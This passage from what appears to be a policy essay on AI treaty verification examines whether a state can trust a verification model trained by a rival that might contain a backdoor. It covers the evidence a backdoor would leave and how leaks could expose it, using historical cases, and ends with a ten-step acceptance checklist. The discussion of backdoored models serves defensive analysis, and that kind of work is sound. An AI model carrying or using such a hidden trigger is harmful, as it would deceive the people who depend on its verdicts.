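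Stored evidence becomes much more useful if a key or an altered record leaks. With the Fourier backdoor, one altered record and its original are enough to expose A. If B later discovers a hidden signature check, it can run the check on all the old records. Any record that passes contains a signature B could not have forged without the signing key, so A would have trouble blaming B for it.

The leak might come from a defector. The University of Kent's *Biopreparat* describes how the Soviet Union concealed a huge biological weapons programme that violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Its full extent emerged only in the 1990s, after two senior insiders defected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblowers will be a key part of verification. However, the Soviet programme involved a vast network of laboratories and factories, while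 perhaps only a handful of people would need to know about a backdoor.

How far the fear of exposure would deter A is uncertain. Edward Warner, a negotiator of New START, told the US Senate while arguing for ratification that inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies. The Crypto AG case gives mixed evidence. According to the Daily Herald, German intelligence left the operation in the early 1990s because it thought the risk of exposure was too great. The CIA bought the German share and continued the operation until 2018.

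Discovering a violation late may also be of little use. Daley points out that B gets no warning if it learns of a forbidden training run only after A has finished and copied the model. B's stored records might deter A from cheating often, since every use of a backdoor adds evidence, but they are less likely to deter A from cheating once for a lasting advantage.

### Questions for the receiving state

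B has other protections, so the general argument for refusing every model trained by a rival fails. B may still have good reason to refuse a particular one. It could work through these questions in order:

1. Can arithmetic or human inspectors do the job? If so, B does not need the model.
2. Can B recompute the training run from code and data that both sides agreed on and a seed they drew jointly? If so, it should use its own copy and concentrate on checking the data and design.
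3. If B cannot recompute the run, will A hand over the weights and let B keep them? B should refuse a model that it can only query.
4. Does the model contain obfuscated parts, unexplained noise or frozen random layers that A generated alone? A should remove them or train the model again.
5. Which words, digits, names and dates in the evidence can A choose? B should remove as many as possible before the model reads a record.
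6. Can a "compliant" verdict stop B from investigating A? B should not accept a treaty that allows this.
7. Can a flag lead to a penalty before human inspectors have confirmed a violation? If so, A could use a backdoor to punish B.
8. How often do A's model and B's own model miss the same test violations? If they nearly always fail together, B should treat them as one model.
9. If A used a backdoor once, would B find out in time to respond? If not, B should assume that it would suffer the full loss L.
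10. After all these precautions, is B's estimate of the chance of a backdoor below G / (G + L)? B should accept the model only if it is.
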